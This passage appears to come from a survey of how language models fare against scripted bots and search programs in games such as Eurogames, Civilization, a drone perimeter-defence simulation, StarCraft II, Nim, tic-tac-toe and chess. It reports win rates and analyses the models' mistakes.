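| Azul | 70 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Harmonies | 167 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Splendor | 81 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Century: Spice Road | 129 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| The Castles of Burgundy | 281 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 41.7% | 87.5% |
| Carcassonne | 142 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 81.2% |
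| 7 Wonders | 54 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 75.0% |
| Ark Nova | 473 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Wingspan | 370 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Average | – | 0.8% | 10.0% | 44.6% | 75.6% |

The three programs had identical schedules, so their scores can be compared fairly with one another. Comparing them with GPT-5.6-Sol is less exact because its scores come from the main study, where it played 12 matches of each game against a different mix of opponents. The programs never played one another and are not part of the main ranking.

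ISMCTS was limited to 1,024 simulations and 18 search steps per decision, and it used the heuristic bot's scoring rules to choose moves in its simulations. The bot earned 10.0% by following those rules, apart from occasional random moves, while ISMCTS earned 44.6% by using them to guide a search. Most of the gap therefore came from the search, which had access to a working copy of the game.

An average of 44.6% would put ISMCTS in the middle of the 12 configurations, between GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash. With 60 matches, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. Half of the heuristic bot's total came from Splendor, and the bot finished last every time in four other games.

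The scores for single games are much less certain. Six matches against two opponents give only 12 comparisons, so beating one more opponent adds 8.3 points. ISMCTS scored 83.3% in Brass by finishing ahead in ten of the 12 comparisons. A player of average strength would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and with ten games in the table, one such result could easily be luck. Its 0% in Wingspan is less likely to be luck, since an average player would finish last in all six matches only once in 729 attempts. ISMCTS also scored below 17% in three other games. There is therefore better evidence that it is weak at some of these games than that it is strong at any particular one.

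Zhang and colleagues did not test why ISMCTS did well in some games and badly in others, so any explanation is conjecture. Hidden cards may be part of the reason, but they don't account for all the results. ISMCTS averaged only 8.3% in Wingspan, 7 Wonders and Ark Nova, where private hands are central, but they are also central to Brass, its best game. It also did poorly in Carcassonne, where players hide nothing. Long matches might be harder to search, but Brass is among the longest games and 7 Wonders is the shortest. The number of legal moves and the quality of the scoring rules may matter too. Running ISMCTS with different numbers of simulations in each game would show whether it just needed more.

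### Why simple rules did better in one study

Simple rule-based players beat most of the models in Cattle Trade but lost badly to the models in DECE. The obvious explanation is that DECE used stronger models. Most of them ran at high effort settings inside coding agents, whereas in Cattle Trade, Müller and Müller limited cheap models to short answers.

The programs also differed. TrackerAgent adjusts its bids to what each opponent can afford, whereas the heuristic bots in DECE mostly follow fixed scores for the available actions. Such rules may also be harder to write for a Eurogame, because the benefits of an early purchase can come many turns later. No model took part in both studies, so their results don't show how much each of these factors matters. A simple first test would be to run GPT-5.6-Sol against the three Cattle Trade programs.

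Müller and Müller did not include a search program, so it is unknown whether one would have beaten Gemini 3 Flash. In DECE, a modest search was competitive in at least some of the games with models that cost several dollars per match.

### Catan and Risk

Programs have competed against each other for longer in Catan, a game in which three or four players collect and trade resources to build settlements. *Playing Catan with Cross-dimensional Neural Network* (2020) reports that an earlier search program, playing against three copies of a scripted bot, won 27% of its games with 1,000 simulations and 49% with 10,000. A player as strong as the bots would win 25%. If search in Eurogames behaves similarly, the search in DECE, which uses 1,024 simulations, may become much stronger with more.

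Tests of language models at Catan have cut the game to two players, so they don't measure play against several rivals. In *Agents of Change* (Belle, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), each model played against a bot that uses alpha-beta search to a depth of two. A player needs ten points to win. With a plain description of the game, GPT-4o and Mistral Large averaged 3.6 points over ten games each, and Claude 3.7 averaged 3.7. A random player averaged 2.3. Instructions written by people raised Claude 3.7's average to 4.1 and GPT-4o's to 3.8, but lowered Mistral Large's to 2.5. The models were far from beating the bot, though all three are now old, and ten games are too few to compare them with one another.

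Some studies use scripted rivals for purposes other than measuring how well a language model plays on its own. In the Risk games of *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), a person faces two heuristic bots, and an AI planner turns the person's wishes into moves. *TriEx* (2026) has language models play poker against five rule-based bots, each with its own style of play, to examine how the models explain their decisions.

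### Civilization

In the computer game Civilization, several rivals build cities, research technologies and fight or bargain with one another over hundreds of turns. They can win by conquest, scientific progress or other means.

In *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model chose the overall strategy in Civilization V, including which kind of victory to pursue, while the game's own AI, as improved by a community of players, moved the units and managed the cities. Across 2,327 complete games, the open models GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6 won about as often as the game's AI did using its own strategy rules.

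*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compared seven models in 307 eight-player games. Knowing who won a game provides little information about the other seven players, so the researchers trained a statistical model to estimate, at each turn, every player's chance of winning the game. They based their ratings mainly on those estimates and set the rating of the game's own strategy rules at 1500. The best language model, Kimi-K2.5, rated 1503, and no model was consistently better than the rules.

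A player with fixed strategy settings and randomly chosen technologies rated 1339. The rating gap gives the game's own rules an expected score of about 72% against this player, so strategy matters in this set-up. The models therefore matched a hand-designed strategist that is much better than none. The same hand-designed program carried out their plans, so the result does not show that they could play the whole game equally well.

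When a weaker model summarized parts of the game state, Kimi-K2.5's rating rose by 67 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 99. Chen and colleagues had a limited budget for Sonnet and warn that its ratings may not have settled.

In Civilization VI, models have tried to control everything themselves, including moving units and running cities. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with a separate benchmark, gave models 76 tools for inspecting the game and issuing orders. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 played a total of 23 games against the game's built-in opponents and won three. The extra work may be one reason these results are much worse than those in Civilization V, but the games, models and opponents also differ.

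A player with several rivals can lose to one it is not watching. The models in Civilization VI saw only the information they queried. Their instructions recommended checking every rival's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In eight of the 20 defeats, the model did not check in the last 20 turns, when a check would have revealed the threat. Andrews and colleagues do not claim that more checking would have saved those games. They call the study a pilot and do not rank the models, because 23 games are too few for a stable ranking. A single game takes two to eight hours and costs roughly $31 to $229.

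## Team games and real-time games

Teammates win or lose together. They have to divide the work and either predict each other's actions or communicate their own. It is hard to work out which of them deserves credit for a win. Real-time games pose a different difficulty because play continues while a model is thinking.

In card games, partners often have to predict each other without talking, as the peasants do in Fight the Landlord. *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent based on Theory of Mind in Guandan* (2024) tested older models such as GPT-4 Turbo in Guandan, another Chinese partnership game, using 40 games against other kinds of agent. If two partners got rid of their cards first and second, their team gained four points and the other team lost four, however much each partner had contributed.

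### One commander or one model per player

Researchers can use one model to direct a whole team or give each player its own model. A single model can easily avoid assigning two players the same task, but it needs every player's information, and its orders have to reach them. Separate models can act on their own observations even when communication fails, but they may all choose the same task. Some systems combine the two approaches, for example by having each model output its preferences and using a fixed procedure to resolve conflicts.

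*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) compares these formats in a simulated perimeter-defence game. Four defenders guard a region for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. A defender stops an intruder by flying into it, which puts both out of the game. If an intruder enters the region, the defenders fail and the episode ends. Each defender sees only a 60-degree cone in front of it and shares its sightings by radio. Once per second, the models choose tasks such as pursuing an intruder, guarding a station or scouting, and hand-written control software flies the defenders.

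In the commander team, one defender's model assigns a task to every defender. In the consensus team, each defender scores its possible tasks with a fixed formula, its own model adjusts the scores, and an auction run over the radio gives each task to the highest bidder. Defenders in the independent team score tasks the same way but hold no auction, so each takes its highest-scoring task.

The formula determines how much a model can change. Before subtracting costs such as distance, it values the pursuit of an intruder at

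*ρ* · (1.2 + *π* · *U* · *O*)

where *U* measures how urgent the threat is and *O* how likely the defender is to catch the intruder in time. In the main study, *ρ* is fixed at 1 and the model can set *π* to 0.5, 1 or 2. If *U* is 0.8 and *O* is 1, the pursuit is worth 1.6, 2.0 or 2.8. Guarding a station is worth at most 0.55 by default, so even the lowest setting usually keeps a defender on a known intruder. Ullah and colleagues call this *low authority*. At *high authority*, the model sets *ρ* anywhere from 0 to 2 and also chooses the formula's weights, so it can drop an intruder altogether.

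### What the perimeter-defence study found

In the main study, Ullah and colleagues ran each of the three teams from 30 starting positions, with two and with four intruders, under five radio conditions, for a total of 900 episodes and 160,788 model calls. Every player on both sides used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model. The table omits the radio condition in which a compromised defender sent false reports.

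| Team | Breaches with two intruders | Breaches with four intruders | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 12 of 120 | 64 of 120 | 32% |
| Independent | 4 of 120 | 65 of 120 | 29% |
| Consensus | 8 of 120 | 28 of 120 | 15% |

The consensus team's overall rate was 17 percentage points below the commander team's (95% interval 9 to 24) and 14 points below the independent team's (6 to 22). All three rates would probably rise in longer episodes. Of the 161 intruders still active at the end of four-intruder episodes, 113 were closing in on the region.

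The commander and independent teams failed about equally often, but in different ways. With perfect radio, two or more independent defenders were on the same task in 68% of the once-per-second checks. The consensus team never duplicated a task in 2,035 checks. The commander seldom duplicated tasks either, but only 16 of the 39,077 tasks it assigned were scouting for intruders. Intruders went unseen for 59% of their time against the commander team, compared with 41% against the consensus team.

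Comparing the independent and consensus teams isolates the effect of the auction. The consensus team also differs from the commander in using the formula, which rewards scouting, so some of its advantage over the commander may come from rules that people wrote into the scores.

Poor communication hurt the commander team most. When Ullah and colleagues limited the radio range, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived, and the commander team's breach rate rose by 18 points (interval 1 to 36). Losing messages in bursts raised its rate by 10 points and receiving false reports raised it by 12, but both intervals include zero. The consensus team's rate changed by at most five points under any condition.

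### A cheap model and a stronger one

Ullah and colleagues then gave some of the defenders GPT-6.1 Sol, a model close to OpenAI's best, while the intruders kept the cheap model. The table shows how many of 30 episodes with four intruders and perfect radio communication ended in a breach.

| Team | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | 14 | 8 |
| Consensus, low authority | 7 | – |
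| Consensus, high authority | 23 | 7 |

The cheap model did badly when given more control over the scores. It set the weights for scouting and guarding stations too low, and intruders went unseen for longer. With the same control, GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the cheap model did without it. The commander and the consensus team also performed about equally with GPT-6.1 Sol, so the auction may matter most when the models are weak. The GPT-6.1 Sol commander handled false reports better, with breaches in 4 of 60 episodes compared with 22 of 60 for the cheap model's commander.

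A stronger model helped against some kinds of deception but not others. In a smaller test with five starting positions, Ullah and colleagues added birds and civilian drones and gave the models a picture of each object. GPT-6.1 Sol lost no defenders to these harmless objects, while each team with the cheap model lost three to five of its 20 defenders. The researchers then replaced the pictures of the intruders with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the intruders from pursuit in about 60% of its decisions, compared with 1% to 16% before. A one-sentence warning in the prompt reduced this to between 0% and 25%.

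The main study has no rule-based team, so it compares ways of organizing language models but does not compare language models with algorithms. A rule-based team would have been easy to add, because the defender already uses the formula's default scores when a call to a model fails. A team that always used those scores with the auction would need no model. The cheap model did much worse when it had more control, so such a team might do as well as the consensus team. Nobody can tell whether the models improved on the formula until someone tests a rule-based team.

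### Language-model teams against scripted teams

Very few published matches pit language-model teams against scripted ones. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini et al., 2026) and *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang et al., 2025) both report contests between teams of two. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports tests of a team of five against opponents that were not all scripted.

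| Source | Game | Who controls the team | Episodes | Result for the language-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hösch and colleagues | King of the Hill, 2 v 2 | One model for both players | 1,000 | 46.4% wins, 51.5% losses |
| Schipper and colleagues | Minecraft contests, 2 v 2 | Shared plan, one model per player | 150 | 46% of points, with ties as half |
| Hawili and colleagues | Team Deathmatch, 5 v 5 | One model per player | 90 | No wins, 13 draws, 77 losses |

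In King of the Hill, two teams fight to occupy a zone for a total of eight seconds. About twice a second, Gemma 3 27B chose whether each of its players would go to the zone, fight, defend the zone or retreat for health. Small neural networks, each trained for one of these skills, controlled movement and shooting. The opposing team followed a *behaviour tree*, a hand-written list of conditions that the program checks in order of priority. The behaviour tree won 52.6% of the decided games, with an interval from about 49% to 56%, so the two teams could be about equal or the behaviour tree could be clearly better. Hösch and colleagues call the teams statistically equivalent because the difference was not significant, but the lack of a significant difference does not establish equivalence.

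The order reversed against human teams, which lost 25.6% of 90 episodes to the language-model team and 13.3% of 90 to the behaviour tree. This is weak evidence because there were only 15 participants, but it fits the idea that people learn to predict a fixed program.

In one of the two-minute Minecraft contests, each team harvests mushrooms, which grow back only if somebody keeps clearing away slime. The scripted teams assign one player to harvest and the other to clear slime, and the harvester helps with the slime when there is nothing to pick. The best language-model system, running GPT-4o, wrote a short plan for the team before each episode, then used a separate model call for each player to turn the plan into code. It scored 46%, while a system that used a single prompt to write code for both players scored 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

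Even the 46% overstates how well the language-model team played, because one of the five opponents in each contest was a team that did nothing. If the language-model team won every episode against that opponent, it took only about a third of the points against the other four. GPT-4o is also an old model.

The most lopsided result is in Team Deathmatch, where a language model won none of its 90 games against nine opponents. Each team has five characters with different abilities, such as a healer who cannot attack and a fighter who can take a lot of damage, and the first to 20 points wins. Hawili and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and called it once per player at every step. It made legal moves, but its players did not work as a team. The record puts its true win rate against those nine opponents below about 4%. The three scripted teams in the benchmark are respectable opponents,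 since the benchmark's strongest trained policy lost to all of them after 40 million training steps and beat them in 579 of 600 games only after 250 million.

There is even less evidence from other team games. In *MageBench* (2024), a model plays football from 108 set positions, but it controls only the player with the ball, and built-in bots control everyone else. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), a language model wrote the program for a three-a-side capture-the-flag team beforehand but did not play the game itself. There appear to be no published matches between language-model and scripted teams in Pommerman, a bomb-laying game for teams of two, or in any contest among three or more teams. Werewolf tournaments among models, such as the roughly 31,500 games reported by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, include no algorithmic opponent, so they do not show how models perform against hand-designed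 algorithms.

### Who earned the result?

A team's win rate gives no information about its individual members, and the obvious personal statistics can be misleading. In the King of the Hill study, a third team used a single neural network trained on the whole game. Overall, it made about two kills for every death, the best ratio of the three teams, but won the fewest games. The behaviour tree had the worst ratio, at 0.4, and won the most. Its players sacrificed themselves to hold the zone, which is what the game rewards. In perimeter defence, counting survivors would be even more misleading, because every defender that stops an intruder is lost.

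Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues separated teammates' contributions in Werewolf by mixing different models within teams and estimating from the results how much each model adds in each role, such as werewolf or doctor. The method takes thousands of games, and it would not work if every team consisted of copies of one model, because no member would ever play without the others.

Hawili and colleagues record 11,192 measurements per game, including how much the healer restored to each teammate. These show what each player did, but not how the team would have done without that player. The software lets researchers fill each place in a team with any kind of player. They could replace one language model with a scripted player, keep the other four members and the opponents the same, and attribute any change in results to the replacement.

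### Giving orders while the game runs

In the perimeter-defence study, the median model call took 2.0 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 5.7 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol. Ullah and colleagues paused the game during each call, so slow answers did not disadvantage the defenders. In the Minecraft contests, the game kept running. Schipper and colleagues measured an average response time of 25 seconds for o3-mini, and its players stood idle for about nine seconds of each two-minute episode while it rewrote their code.

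StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies, is the main test of real-time play. In most StarCraft II systems, the language model does not control individual units. Park and colleagues have the model choose from 72 high-level actions, such as training a unit or researching an upgrade. In *Adaptive Command* (2025), a behaviour tree plays the game and the model only adjusts it to follow a person's instructions.

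*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between a slow model and a fast one. The slow model, GPT-6 Astra, writes a plan that sets economic goals, spending priorities and whether to attack or hold back. Each plan takes about 28 seconds to arrive, and in the four games the system won, a new one came roughly every 51 seconds. Between plans, the fast model, JEV, picks an order about once a second from a list of currently possible orders, with a median response time of 0.42 seconds. Scripted code makes that list, chooses where each building goes, distributes the workers and gives the units their individual commands.

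The code also enforces the plan. A new base costs 400 minerals. When JEV played alone, it kept buying cheaper things, never held more than 335 minerals and stayed on one base for the whole game. In the combined system, GPT-6 Astra requested a second base after a minute and a half, and a hand-written rule then delayed less important purchases until there were enough minerals. JEV ordered the base at 2:57.

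### Which difficulty levels the models beat

StarCraft II's built-in opponent has ten difficulty levels, listed in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025). Levels 1 to 7 play by the normal rules, while levels 8 to 10 have unfair advantages, beginning with extra vision at level 8. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) equates level 5 with a beginner and level 6 with an above-average human player. The table also includes results from *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) and, for historical context, from TextStarCraft II, the first system in which language models played the game.

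| System | Model | Games per level | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II | GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 60% | – | – |
| Wu and Hu | GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 75% | – | – |
| Wu and Hu | GPT-4o mini | 40 | 67.5% | 30% | – |
| *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 70% | 85% | – |
| *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 20 | 85% | 95% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra with JEV | 1 or 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

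Ma and colleagues' system also lost its only game at level 8. All the games used the same map and the same pair of factions, so the two wins at level 7 show that the system can beat that opponent, but not how often. A game cost $3.71 on average, 96% of which went to GPT-6 Astra. Level 7 is far below the best machine play. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a trained system, rivalled top professionals in 2019.

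The surrounding software seems to matter as much as the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, won 85% of its games at level 6, where GPT-3.5 had won 8% in TextStarCraft II. It did better at level 6 than at level 5, which is probably luck. In another comparison in the paper that reports the 85% result, it won only 55% at level 6.

An experiment by Wu and Hu shows more clearly how much the scripts contribute. Their system stores the moves a rule-based program made in five games that the program won. At each moment, the system copies the move from the most similar stored situation, and the language model occasionally adds moves of its own. Without the model's additions, the system still won 60% of its games at level 5, compared with 67.5% for the full version with GPT-4o mini, so most of the success at that level came from the hand-designed player's recorded moves. At level 6, the full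 version won 30% and the version without the model's additions won 17.5%, but with 40 games each, that difference could still be chance.

### Small battles and microRTS

Ma and colleagues also tested their system in 105 small battles in which the game waited for its answers, so slow responses could not have caused its losses. GPT-6 Astra wrote one plan for each map, and JEV chose an action for every unit. The system won seven battles and lost 98, and JEV alone won three. Like the independent defenders, the units had trouble dividing tasks. The game rejected 500 healing orders because another healer was already treating the same patient, and JEV often repeated the order instead of choosing someone else. JEV also tended to keep attacking while a unit's weapon was reloading, when the unit could have stepped away from an enemy beside it.

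MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game for research, has a wider range of hand-designed opponents. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) notes that the number of possible moves grows exponentially with the number of units. If each of five units has ten options, a player has 100,000 combinations at every step. This may be why scripts have done well against search programs. A script called CoacAI won the 2020 competition, and a basic MCTS program finished ninth, behind two simple scripts that attack as early as possible.

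In *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025), a language model makes a new plan every 200 steps, while the competing bots choose an action at every step. The paper reports that this method had the highest win rate of those it compared. It describes its 13 opponents as scripted, although its list labels seven as MCTS-based. The 13 opponents range from CoacAI to a bot that moves at random and a passive one, so an average over all of them would show little about whether the model can beat the strong ones.

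## What the mistakes show about strategic reasoning

A chess player may lose because they misread the board, missed a reply two moves ahead or misjudged a position. The score is the same in each case, so it doesn't show which ability the player lacked. Researchers can separate these causes only with tests that isolate one ability at a time.

### Seven abilities and how to isolate them

| Ability | A test that isolates it |
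|---|---|
| Tracking the state | Give a position and a list of moves, and ask for the exact position that results |
| Knowing the rules | Show a position and ask for every legal move of one piece |
| Looking ahead | Supply the legal moves in positions where the most attractive one loses to a reply |
| Judging positions | Ask who stands better and by how much, and compare the answer with an engine's |
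| Managing resources | Keep the cards and rivals the same and change only the player's money |
| Modelling opponents | Use opponents with different fixed habits and check whether the player adapts to each |
| Staying consistent | Present the same position on its own and late in a long game, and compare the moves |

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) contains 3,500 chess questions. Some give a position and up to 15 moves and ask for the resulting position. Others ask the model to pick Stockfish's evaluation from a short list. Results on the tactics questions are harder to interpret because only the first move of a puzzle is scored, so a model can get the point without seeing why the move works. The models tested had weaknesses in every category. To test knowledge of the rules, Liu and colleagues include trick questions that ask for the legal moves from an empty square or for a piece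 whose side is not to move. The correct answer is that there are none.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tests opponent modelling with a horse-racing game in which each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players pick an unused horse at the same time, and the faster one wins a point. Picking at random is safe because no opponent can exploit it, so a player should deviate only against a predictable opponent. Language models are poor at producing random choices, so Yang gave them a random suggestion each round and recorded whether they took it. The stronger models, such as o4-mini, played more randomly against each other and exploited predictable opponents. They followed the suggestions most clearly when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, so they may have accepted this advice rather than worked out the strategy themselves.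 Each pair played only ten tournaments.

Resource management is harder to isolate. A model that overpaid in Cattle Trade may have budgeted badly or misjudged what the card was worth.

A model that plays one game well may play another badly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in Game Arena's chess tournament but eighth of ten at poker, where it folded too readily. When an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, it gave up its big blind 44% of the time, compared with 8% for the winner, GPT-5.2. Raising often didn't guarantee a good result either. GPT-5 mini opened with a raise on 98% of its hands and GPT-5.2 on 92%, yet GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that much of the gap between the two came from the later betting rounds.

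### Three simple games with known answers

In a game that a computer can solve completely, every move is either right or wrong. In August 2026, Jakub Rada and Viliam Lisý tested nine models on such games in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. The games included tic-tac-toe and a version of Nim in which players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last stone loses. Each model played each game 100 times against each of three opponents, which were a random mover, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with 1,000 simulations, and a perfect minimax player.

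The table counts a move as optimal if the perfect player could have chosen it, and leaves out positions where all legal moves are equally good. A model can at best draw against the perfect player in tic-tac-toe. In Nim, the second player can always win, so a model can win at most 50 of its 100 games.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe: optimal moves | Tic-tac-toe: draws with the perfect player | Nim: wins against the perfect player | Nim: wins against MCTS |
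|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 76 | 44 | 72 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 80 | 47 | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 84 | 49 | 68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 90 | 50 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 91 | 50 | 95 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 91 | 50 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 96 | 50 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99 | 50 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Most of these models play tic-tac-toe worse than a careful person, who can learn to draw every game. Even small error rates matter because nearly every mistake lost the game and, judging from the intervals, each game had only about two scored decisions. GPT-5 mini erred on 7.8% of those decisions and lost 16 games.

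A perfect opponent also tests a player in a limited range of positions. GPT-5 mini won 49 of the 50 Nim games it could win against perfect play but lost 12 of 100 to the random mover, more than twice as many as any other model. It must have made mistakes in positions that rarely arise against good play.

Only three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2) played Connect Four, with ten games per opponent rather than 100. Each beat the random mover every time and won no games against MCTS with 5,000 simulations. With ten games, a model's true win rate against MCTS could still be as high as 28%. The models lasted 10.3 moves on average, whereas with perfect play each side makes at least 20. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models go wrong in the opening, but they did not score the Connect Four moves. A single missed threat on the ninth or tenth move would also produce games this short.

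### What one Nim move requires

The Nim games start with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose the first player takes three stones from the largest pile, leaving 1, 3, 5 and 4. The second player now has 13 legal moves, and only one of them wins. To find it, write each pile as a sum of fours, twos and ones:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
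| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The winning move makes all three totals even. Here the totals for the twos and the ones are odd, so the player has to change both of those digits in a single pile. Changing them in the pile of 3 turns it into 0. Changing them in any other pile would make that pile larger (1 would become 2, 5 would become 6 and 4 would become 7), and players cannot add stones, so the winning move is to take the whole pile of 3.

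Now suppose the opponent takes the pile of 5, leaving piles of 1 and 4. The same rule recommends cutting the 4 down to 1, but that loses, because the opponent takes one of the two remaining stones and the player has to take the last. When a move would leave only piles of one stone, the player must leave an odd number of them. Here that means taking all four stones, so that the opponent has to take the last one.

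A player who knows the method has to read the piles correctly, do exact arithmetic and remember the exception for the endgame, but needs no judgment and hardly any lookahead. A program can do without the method, because it can work out the winner from each of just 384 combinations of pile sizes. Rada and Lisý think the short formula is why models handle Nim better than tic-tac-toe, where a player has to notice threats on a board.

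### Whether memory of past games helped

Rada and Lisý also built a system that lets GPT-5 nano learn from its own games without retraining. After each game, the model reviews each of its moves separately, so a good move in a lost game still counts as good. After every 20 games, it condenses the reviews into about 20 general rules. In a new game, the prompt contains those rules and the eight stored positions most similar to the current one.

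After 100 learning games, the system drew 86.8% of its tic-tac-toe games against the perfect player, averaged over ten runs. It drew 81.8% with a simpler memory that labelled every move with the result of its game, and 82.6% with reviews but without the general rules.

The full system made the optimal move 97.0% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the same model at the same effort without a memory. Some of that gain may come from splitting each decision into planning and execution. Tic-tac-toe also has so few positions that the system may have stored most of the ones it needed. It is still unclear whether such a memory helps in larger games.

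### Where chess games go wrong

To find the stage at which Game Arena's chess games were decided, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues converted Stockfish's evaluation of each position into a chance of winning, adjusted for game length, and averaged the results for each model. The models' chances were roughly equal in the opening and diverged in the middlegame. By the end, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was almost certain to beat most opponents, though its games against Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed near even.

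This pattern is partly a result of the method. Every game starts even and mistakes add up, so the averages would move apart even if the weaker player made mistakes at a constant rate. The average loss per move in each phase would be a better measure of where the models go wrong.

Illegal attempts also came late. In games with many retries, the weaker models made only about 10% to 20% of their illegal attempts in the first half. One common fault was a move that left the model's own king in check. The models failed to apply the rules even though the prompt contained the current position and all the earlier moves.

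Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that memorized openings partly explain the pattern. A model that has read thousands of games with the Sicilian Defence can continue one without working out which moves are legal. But checks are also rarer in the opening, which would produce the same pattern without memorization. Retries were also more frequent against stronger opponents, perhaps because they gave more checks.

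The ranking was almost unchanged in the second tournament, which used 20 set openings, so it does not depend on the players' favourite opening. The models still diverged in the middlegame, and illegal move attempts still came late. But the test cannot rule out an effect from memorized openings in general, because each set opening is just one popular move by each side, and the models have probably read many games with all 20. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking the board from a list of moves, similarly cautions that success on unseen human games may still come from memorized openings and common patterns.

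### Four explanations for the losses

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Models match patterns and do not plan | They play much worse in unfamiliar positions, although the rules are the same |
| They plan but lose track of the state | Supplying the position and the legal moves removes most errors |
| They had too little reasoning effort | More reasoning closes the gap |
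| The algorithm has exact data and a simulator | The gap shrinks when both sides have the same tools |

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence gives each of them some support.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

The strongest evidence for pattern matching comes from Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They asked models for the best move in three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions each appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, the less familiar ones arise after ten random moves by each side, and the strange ones have the pieces on random squares.

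| Model and measure | Familiar | Less familiar | Strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort, average loss | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate effort, average loss | 12 | 72 | 299 |

Losses are measured in hundredths of a pawn, and an illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000. Several of the GPT-5 figures were calculated from averages and percentages in the paper. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

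Some of the decline is due to harder positions. Across the three sets, the average loss of the engine Leela Chess Zero ranged from 4 to 54, so its highest was about 14 times its lowest. For GPT-5 at minimal effort, the highest was about 16 times the lowest. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves better evidence because the rules are the same in every position. But a random arrangement can put the player's king in check, which leaves few legal moves and rarely happens in well-known openings. Comparing strange and familiar positions with the same number of legal moves would be fairer.

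Rada and Lisý changed the description of the game instead of the positions. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit on a three-by-three grid where every line adds up to 15. A harder version adds five to every number, which makes the winning total 30, and another turns the numbers into jumps across a river. The table shows how often the models made an optimal move.

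| Model | Standard | Total of 15 | Total of 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |

If the models had only memorized tic-tac-toe boards, all of them should have done badly in the disguised versions. Most did not, and all five had a lower error rate with a total of 15 than on the ordinary board, though GPT-5 nano's was only slightly lower. Two models still did more than 20 points worse with the river story. The results are evidence against simple recall of positions, but a model may still recognize the game and use strategies it remembers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its reasoning summaries for the total of 30, but it could have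 recognized the game without naming it.

### Lookahead that hardly affects the move

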